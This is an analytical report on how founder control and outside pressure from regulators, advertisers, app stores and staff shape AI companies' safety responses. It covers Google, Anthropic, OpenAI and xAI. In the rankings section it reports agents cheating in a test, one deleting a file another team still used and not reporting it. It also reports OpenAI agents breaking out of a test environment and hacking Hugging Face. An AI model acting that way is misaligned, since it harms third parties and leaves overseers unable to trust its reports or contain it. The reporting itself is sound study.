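Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had expected the feature to return within weeks. Google began restoring it on 28 August, after 188 days, at first only for paying customers using English. The new version used a different image model and refused to make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children.

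Google's response looks far more cautious than xAI's in January 2026. Google withdrew a category of images for six months because some were historically absurd and offensive. xAI limited its image editor to subscribers while Grok was undressing real people in images, but never withdrew the tool entirely.

Control may explain part of that difference, but so may what the founders and managers wanted. Google's leaders did not want the pictures Gemini made, whereas Musk defended his tool. The images also hurt Google's reputation more directly than they hurt anyone else. Alphabet's market value fell by about $90 billion, or roughly 4.5%, on 26 February. Image generation earned Google very little, so keeping it switched off cost the company little.

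Google did not immediately extend better testing to its other products. In May 2024 it added AI-written summaries to its search results in the United States, and some of them contained advice to put glue on pizza or eat rocks. Google limited the feature within weeks and described more than a dozen changes to it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to stop commercial pressure from overriding its public purpose. The trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in the company, and existing trustees choose their successors. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

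Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before listing its shares, describes a single Class T share that lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. It also describes a single Class F share for a company owned by the seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic is therefore a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, as SpaceX is.

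Anthropic is still not founder-controlled in the strict sense, because its founders cannot elect most of the board and no founder holds the Class F share alone. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the split among public shareholders. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain for 90 days. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he expects the founders to largely run the company as long as enough of them stay.

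The wedge between the founders' share of the votes and their share of the equity is very wide. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares and values a separate block of 846.8 million at about 5% of the company. The seven founders together therefore own roughly 10% of the company and hold at least five times that share of the votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the equity and raise the ratio of votes to equity to 25. By the measure Masulis and colleagues used, that is far more extreme than Musk's position at SpaceX or Zuckerberg's at Facebook in 2016.

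So small a stake gives the founders' own wishes great weight in the model. Suppose the seven act as one and value a precaution at $20 million for its own sake. They will accept it at a net cost to the company of up to

$20 million/*a*

which is $200 million with 10% of the equity and $1 billion with 2%. A wish to avoid the precaution would carry the same weight. Trustees have no stake at all, so fines and profits should affect their decisions only through the company's mission. Whether either group favours safety depends on its members and not on the arithmetic.

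### A delay that no incident prompted

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to steal the model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety-related work. The delay did not affect models already on sale.

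Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident caused the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI may develop, estimated that the six-week delay to one model would postpone them by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but notes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, including much of the work that would feed into the model.

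Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving later models. If the company did this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the group's model predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If such a period lasted six more generations of models, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

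The delay is still evidence that a founder's discretion can favour caution. No regulator had ordered it, and Amodei announced it when competitors were close behind. A hired chief executive might have struggled to justify the lost time to investors. Goshen and Hamdani's argument applies to this situation if it is extended to safety.

But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), which cites Reuters. The announcement may also have served the company's interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit and that they push rivals to follow. He also presents the company's steps as a demonstration of laws he would like to see.

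Anthropic had earlier used the same discretion to weaken a firmer promise. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, says that Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause unilaterally if its models crossed certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. Under the newest version, Anthropic would consider such a pause only if its competitors also paused. A voluntary delay whose length and timing the chief executive can choose protects the public less than a rule he cannot easily change.

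In March 2026 the Washington Post reported a link between Anthropic's technology and an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 girls. Krishan writes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that even if it had been used in the strike, this would not break the company's rules because a human had made the final decision. Nong objected that the rules restrict types of use but not outcomes. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models that February and lost a contract over it, so the company is willing to lose business to defend its limits, but in this case Amodei defended the limits as they stood.

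### Rankings across labs

Two comparisons of AI companies seem to support the case against founder control. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+ and xAI got an F. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where a C is worth 2.

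One of the six areas is governance and accountability, so a company's structure could raise its score, which would make the comparison circular. The companies rank in the same order without that area, with average grades in the other five of about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI.

Five companies are too few to show that control explains the results. DeepSeek also failed, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly holds about 84% of it, which fits the pattern. But Meta, which also has a controlling founder, did better than both DeepSeek and xAI. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that he could not say whether the top three did well because they are American or because they are the richest companies and have worked on AI longest. All three have also retreated from their commitments to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic attached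 similar conditions to theirs, and Google DeepMind dropped its commitment, as Meta did.

The second comparison measures models directly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

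| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates for OpenAI's and Google's newest models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The rates for Google's models differ by almost 55 percentage points, more than the gap between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The same people controlled Google throughout, so training methods and the age of a model must matter a great deal. Kolter, who chaired OpenAI's safety committee at the time of its restructuring, also co-founded Gray Swan, which is a reason for other testers to repeat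 the result.

Neither comparison measures how a company responds to an incident. The index grades policies, disclosures and known harms at one point in time, and the cheating rate describes a model's behavior when it was tested. A company could release a model that cheats often and correct it within a week. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's low cheating rate in November is encouraging after that breach, but it doesn't show how quickly or openly the company responded.

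### Response record

| Point | OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | Google's images of people, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Changed the system prompt within two days and began withdrawing the update on the third. | Released parental controls after 34 days. | Stopped all images of people the day after acknowledging the errors. |
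| Whether the cause was fixed | Largely. OpenAI withdrew the update and promised tests for flattery. | Partly. OpenAI improved its models' answers, but a teenager could refuse or end a parent's link. | Largely. Google replaced the image model and tightened its limits before restoring the feature. |
| Whether the fix held | Partly. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o for paying users after they protested in August 2025, and removed it in February 2026. | Disputed. Eight states sued in October 2026 over harm to minors. | Unclear. Google kept the feature off for 188 days, but its search summaries suffered from poor testing that May. |
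| What was admitted | Said it had made the wrong call and explained how its tests had missed the problem. | Said its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but denied responsibility for the death. | Pichai and Brin both accepted that Google was at fault. |
| Who or what changed | Testing and launch rules. Altman stayed. | Parental controls and, through the restructuring, a safety committee with power to halt releases. Altman stayed. | Testing and launch procedures. Pichai stayed. |

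## Which outside pressures changed what these firms did

With the threat of dismissal included, the model of the founder's choice predicts that a founder will make a fix when

*a*(*pF* + *D*) + *L* + *qJ* > *aC* + *B*

A founder bears fines (*pF*) and lost business (*D*) only in proportion to their share of the equity, *a*, but bears personal liability (*L*) and the risk of losing the job (*qJ*) in full. Most regulators, customers and investors can hurt only the company, so they have to threaten a large loss to change a founder's mind. The earlier cases show how well five kinds of pressure worked.

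| Lever | Term it acts on | Where it worked | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to change a product | *pF*, because refusal brings a near-certain penalty | Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" in California | Crashes continued after Tesla's Autopilot recall |
| Loss of market access | *D* | xAI promised safeguards to countries that had blocked Grok | Grok still made sexualised images of real people |
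| Personal liability | *L* | Musk gave up Tesla's chair two days after the SEC sued him | He stayed chief executive, and the SEC was back in court within five months |
| Capital | *D* | Neumann and Kalanick lost their extra votes | SpaceX sold its shares without changing its terms |
| Shareholder votes | *q* | No case found | Facebook's outside shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg |

Orders can affect a company after public attention fades because they also bind its later decisions. New Mexico's order bars Meta from weakening its protections for five years, and Facebook's 2019 privacy order lasts 20 years. An order also makes clear what a company could lose by refusing. California's order, for example, put Tesla's licences at risk.

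A threat to market access is stronger when the market is large. Tesla could not easily do without California, whereas Meta told New Mexico, a much smaller market, that one proposed requirement would force it to leave. The countries that blocked Grok gave up their leverage by lifting the blocks within weeks.

Capital produced the most lasting change, since neither Neumann nor Kalanick regained his extra votes. But investors used their capital to change who controlled the company, and this did not make Uber's test cars safer. Shareholder votes failed at Facebook because outside investors had too few votes, and at Tesla because they chose to reward Musk.

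### The European fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, about $140 million (Chan, 2025, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*). It was the first fine under the Digital Services Act. According to Eunews (2025), €45 million was for X's blue checkmarks, which anyone could buy without X meaningfully verifying their identity. The rest was for keeping an inadequate public archive of advertisements and for obstructing researchers who wanted access to public data.

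The legal maximum is 6% of annual worldwide revenue. In an AFP report carried by Fortune (2024), 6% of X's revenue came to about $200 million, which implies revenue of about $3.3 billion. The fine was therefore roughly

$140 million / $3.3 billion ≈ 4.2%

of a year's revenue, or 70% of the maximum for a single breach. AFP treated the maximum as applying to each breach separately. On that reading, X could have faced $600 million for three breaches, and the Commission imposed less than a quarter of that.

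The maximum fine also depends on whose revenue counts. The Commission can treat businesses under the same controlling owner as one and count their combined revenue, so founder control can expose a company to larger fines. AFP calculated that counting all of Musk's companies would raise the maximum to over $6 billion per breach, mostly because of Tesla's sales. But Fortune's *Musk empire risks being targeted by EU for potential X fines* (2024) reported that Tesla would be exempt because it was publicly traded and Musk did not fully control it.

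X is contesting the fine in court but has agreed to change its practices. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a plan, approved on 16 July, to improve the advertising archive and give eligible researchers free access to public data. X will also stop using its terms of service to forbid those researchers from collecting public data themselves. This could help outsiders measure the next failure on X, as they tried to with Grok's sexualised images.

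The threat of further penalties may have mattered more than the fine. According to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026), continued non-compliance could cost X up to 5% of its daily worldwide turnover. With revenue of $3.3 billion, that is about $460,000 a day or $167 million a year, which is more than the fine. The penalties would continue until X complied.

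It is too early to say whether the changes will last. X has six months from the plan's approval to carry it out, and an independent audit will follow. In June, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had called the plan insufficient because of weaknesses in the planned audit. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan anyway.

### X's promises to Ofcom

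Britain obtained its own promises from X without fining it. In May 2026 Ofcom (2026) accepted X's commitment to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% within 48 hours. X also agreed to block British access to accounts it found were run by terrorist organisations, and to send Ofcom performance figures every quarter for a year. Ofcom was already investigating Grok's images on X, so X had reason to think a fine was possible, which raises *p* in the model.

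X met the review targets in its first quarterly report, according to The News International, but Ofcom still doubted that it was removing illegal posts effectively. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* adds that the same material seemed to reappear and that outside experts gave mixed accounts of whether X had kept working with them. PoliticsHome reported accusations that X was failing to remove racist abuse after it made its promises.

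Part of this gap arises because the targets measure how quickly X reviews reports, not whether it decides correctly or keeps removed posts from returning. X could meet both targets and still leave a great deal of illegal material online. X also supplies the figures, although Ofcom plans to check them with its own tests.

### Advertisers

Advertisers can impose losses much faster than regulators can. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit, which accused the company of tolerating hate speech. On 26 June, just before the boycott began, Unilever said it would stop advertising on Facebook in the United States, and Facebook's shares fell 8%. Zuckerberg announced some concessions the same day: labels for newsworthy posts that broke the rules and a wider ban on hateful advertisements.

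He then told employees that the company would not change its policies because of a threat to any percentage of its revenue, and that the advertisers would soon return. The figures supported his confidence. Facebook's revenue in the third quarter of 2020 was $21.5 billion, 22% higher than a year earlier. Its 100 largest advertisers had provided only 16% of revenue in the previous quarter, so even if all of them had left for a month, Facebook would have lost about

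16% × 1/12 ≈ 1.3%

of a year's revenue. The pandemic was also pushing shoppers online, which may have hidden some of the damage.

X depended much more on large brands. In November 2023, Apple, Disney, IBM and others stopped advertising there after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and a report showed advertisements next to pro-Nazi material. Musk later called his post foolish, but also told the departing advertisers, with an obscenity, that he did not want them back.

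X's advertising revenue was about $2.5 billion in 2023, compared with $4.5 billion in 2021, the last full year before Musk bought the company. Advertisers had been leaving since he took over, so most of the fall came before the November boycott. The loss of roughly $2 billion a year was about 14 times the later European fine, yet Musk did not restore the stricter moderation that many advertisers wanted. He may have expected them to return, or he may have valued looser rules enough to accept the loss, as a founder in the model with a large enough *B* accepts almost any *D*.

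In August 2024 Musk's company X sued a group of advertisers, accusing them of organising an illegal boycott, and the industry body that had coordinated their standards closed within days. In June 2025 the FTC allowed two large advertising agencies to merge only if they agreed not to steer spending away from publishers on political grounds. Individual companies can still stop advertising on X, but organising a joint withdrawal has become riskier.

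### App stores

Apple and Google could cut an app off from most smartphones, which would hurt its business much more suddenly than a boycott. On 9 January 2026 three American senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok from their app stores because of the sexualised images, but neither did.

Apple pressured xAI privately. NBC News later reported on a letter in which Apple told senators that both apps had broken its rules. Apple rejected a revised version of Grok as inadequate and warned that it could remove the app, then approved a later version after more changes. No similar account of Google's dealings with xAI appears to be public.

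X limited image editing that January while regulators in several countries were acting, but a private threat from Apple may also have contributed to the decision. Reuters' tests of Grok showed that the limits were incomplete.

Apple and Google are also unreliable enforcers, because both earn commission on subscriptions sold through their app stores and Google competes directly with xAI. Apple had a further reason for caution because xAI had sued it in August 2025, alleging that it favoured ChatGPT.

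### Staff

An AI company that loses its researchers will build worse products, so departures also affect *D*. All eleven people who founded xAI with Musk had reportedly left by the end of March 2026. Igor Babuschkin, who left in August 2025, said he wanted to fund research on AI safety. Another co-founder, Greg Yang, stepped back because of illness. Musk said that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it.

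Losing co-founders does not seem to have made xAI more cautious, and few of them publicly blamed its safety record. They left separately over nearly two years, which gave Musk time to replace them. At OpenAI, by contrast, employees with job offers from Microsoft got Sam Altman's dismissal reversed within days by threatening to leave together.

Staff have power when they act together and can easily go elsewhere, but they may not use it for safety. OpenAI's employees used it to bring back a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted. People who leave over safety one at a time may make the problem worse, because fewer people who would object remain at the company.

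### Making the owner liable

The EU has started to test how far owners can be held personally liable. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X decision reveals about how the DSA is enforced*, the Commission addressed its decision to X's European company, two holding companies above it, and Musk, whom it considered to have decisive influence over them.

Musk said that the EU's fine for DSA violations applied to him personally. The Commission said he was wrong and that X would have to pay, according to Brandstätter (2025) in *X will have to pay fine, EU Commission says after Musk criticism*. Musk still took the decision seriously enough to challenge it himself. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three court cases filed on 16 February 2026: one by X and a holding company, one by X.AI Holdings and one by Musk.

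In the model, a founder with 40% of the equity bears $56 million of a $140 million fine if it is imposed on the company, and all of it if it is imposed on the founder personally. For someone as rich as Musk, even the larger sum may matter less than having to testify, which Zuckerberg avoided when the Delaware suit settled.

None of the cases yet shows personal liability making an AI product safer. The SEC's suit against Musk concerned a tweet about Tesla's finances, and New Mexico's suit against him over Grok has just begun. The model's prediction that personal liability most affects founders with small stakes is therefore largely untested.

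### What weakens the levers

The American government has repeatedly sided with Musk's companies in court. On 24 September 2026, the Justice Department said it had applied to support X's challenge to the European fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In July, it had asked to join a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre in Mississippi. The civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups allege in that case that xAI lacks a required permit and is endangering the health of nearby families.

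The Justice Department cannot decide the European case, and a Commission spokesman said the Commission was ready to defend its position in court. But American politics may already have delayed the fine. AFP reported, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, that the investigation had appeared to stall and that officials in Brussels had to consider how President Trump would react. If companies expect governments to hesitate, *p* falls even when the maximum fine stays the same. This protection comes from Musk's political importance and Washington's dislike of European regulation, so it might not help other controlling founders.

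Companies can also challenge a law in court before anyone enforces it. In April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as loans, jobs, insurance and school admissions. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that xAI called the law's requirements "onerous" and unconstitutional. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and in May, before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one. The suit was probably only part of the reason, because Colorado's governor and other leading Democrats had already criticised the law and a working group had proposed changes in March.

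Other outside pressures fail because the law does not cover the product. Ofcom could not include the standalone Grok service in its inquiry into illegal images because of limits in Britain's Online Safety Act, though it could still consider whether xAI kept children away from pornography.

By October, according to Punto Informatico, Musk's company had blocked people with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography in the standalone Grok app. Users could get around the block with a VPN, which disguises their location. This is consistent with xAI responding most readily where a regulator had legal power over it, but the timing does not prove that Ofcom caused the change.

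Slow procedure weakens legal pressure even when the law clearly applies. xAI can change Grok's instructions in hours, but more than three years will have passed between the Commission opening its investigation of X in December 2023 and X's deadline to finish its changes. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* notes that even after the fine, X had 60 working days to propose changes to its checkmarks and 90 to correct the other breaches. A founder who can earn 15% a year on the money will value a fine three years away at about two-thirds of its amount.

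Some of this delay protects the accused company, because Ofcom must let X respond to provisional findings before making a final decision. Ofcom also argues that a fair process makes its decisions more likely to stand. But the people in the images have already been harmed by the time a regulator finishes.

### Stronger powers for Ofcom

On 6 October 2026 Ofcom's head of online safety, Oliver Griffiths, suggested several ways to speed up enforcement in a letter to a House of Lords committee. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, concentrated on court orders that make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a service or make internet providers block it. Ofcom can now seek such an order only while a breach continues. His suggestions would:

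- let Ofcom seek an order against a service that has stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again
- allow an order solely because a company has not paid a fine
- make urgent temporary orders available when Ofcom has grounds to suspect a breach, instead of having to show that one is likely
- let an existing order cover copies of a blocked site without another court hearing

Griffiths also raised the possibility of letting Ofcom itself order urgent temporary changes, because applying to a court is slow. This power would have been the most useful one in January, when nine days passed between Ofcom's first contact with X and the limits on image editing for all users. With it, Ofcom might have ordered X to suspend the feature during the investigation.

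None of these suggestions would bring every use of the standalone Grok app under the act. Parliament would have to widen the act's scope as well as strengthen Ofcom's powers.

The case for linking orders to unpaid fines is strong for small foreign sites but weaker for AI companies. Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total, but only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000. Most of its early targets were small services based overseas. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more often, partly because they tend to have British assets that courts can seize.

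### Free speech and due process

Critics argue that these powers threaten free speech. ADF International's *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026) calls the Digital Services Act an online censorship law, and US House Republicans have accused the Commission of targeting X for permitting open debate. PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* quotes Stanford legal scholar Daphne Keller, who replied that the fine enforced "normal, boring laws" similar to some in America.

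Keller has the better argument about this fine. It concerned misleading checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data, and the approved plan requires X to reveal more information without removing any opinions. The objection is stronger against blocking, because a block on X in Britain would cut users off from millions of lawful posts to stop one chatbot feature. Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek blocks routinely because of their effect on free expression. An order to suspend image editing would restrict far less speech, which is a good reason to prefer it.

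Urgent orders raise a different problem because a regulator would act on suspicion before the company had fully answered. Griffiths acknowledged that a power to impose temporary changes would need limits and safeguards. An early expiry date and a quick right of appeal would reduce the harm from a mistaken order, although the company might still lose customers in the meantime.

The case against owner liability is partly about fairness. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission relied on undisclosed evidence and fined the company for a period before the company existed. It also objects to treating Musk and his companies as a single business when nobody has shown that he misused their separate legal identities. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. If the first two are correct, the Commission's decision has serious defects.

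The Commission's approach is practical because a controlling founder can order a fix that nobody else at the company can force through. But control of a company does not prove that the founder knew about a particular failure or chose to allow it. Holding founders liable for their own decisions or false statements avoids much of this difficulty. Zuckerberg's duty to certify Facebook's compliance with its privacy order works this way, and New Mexico will have to prove that Musk himself was responsible for Grok's images.
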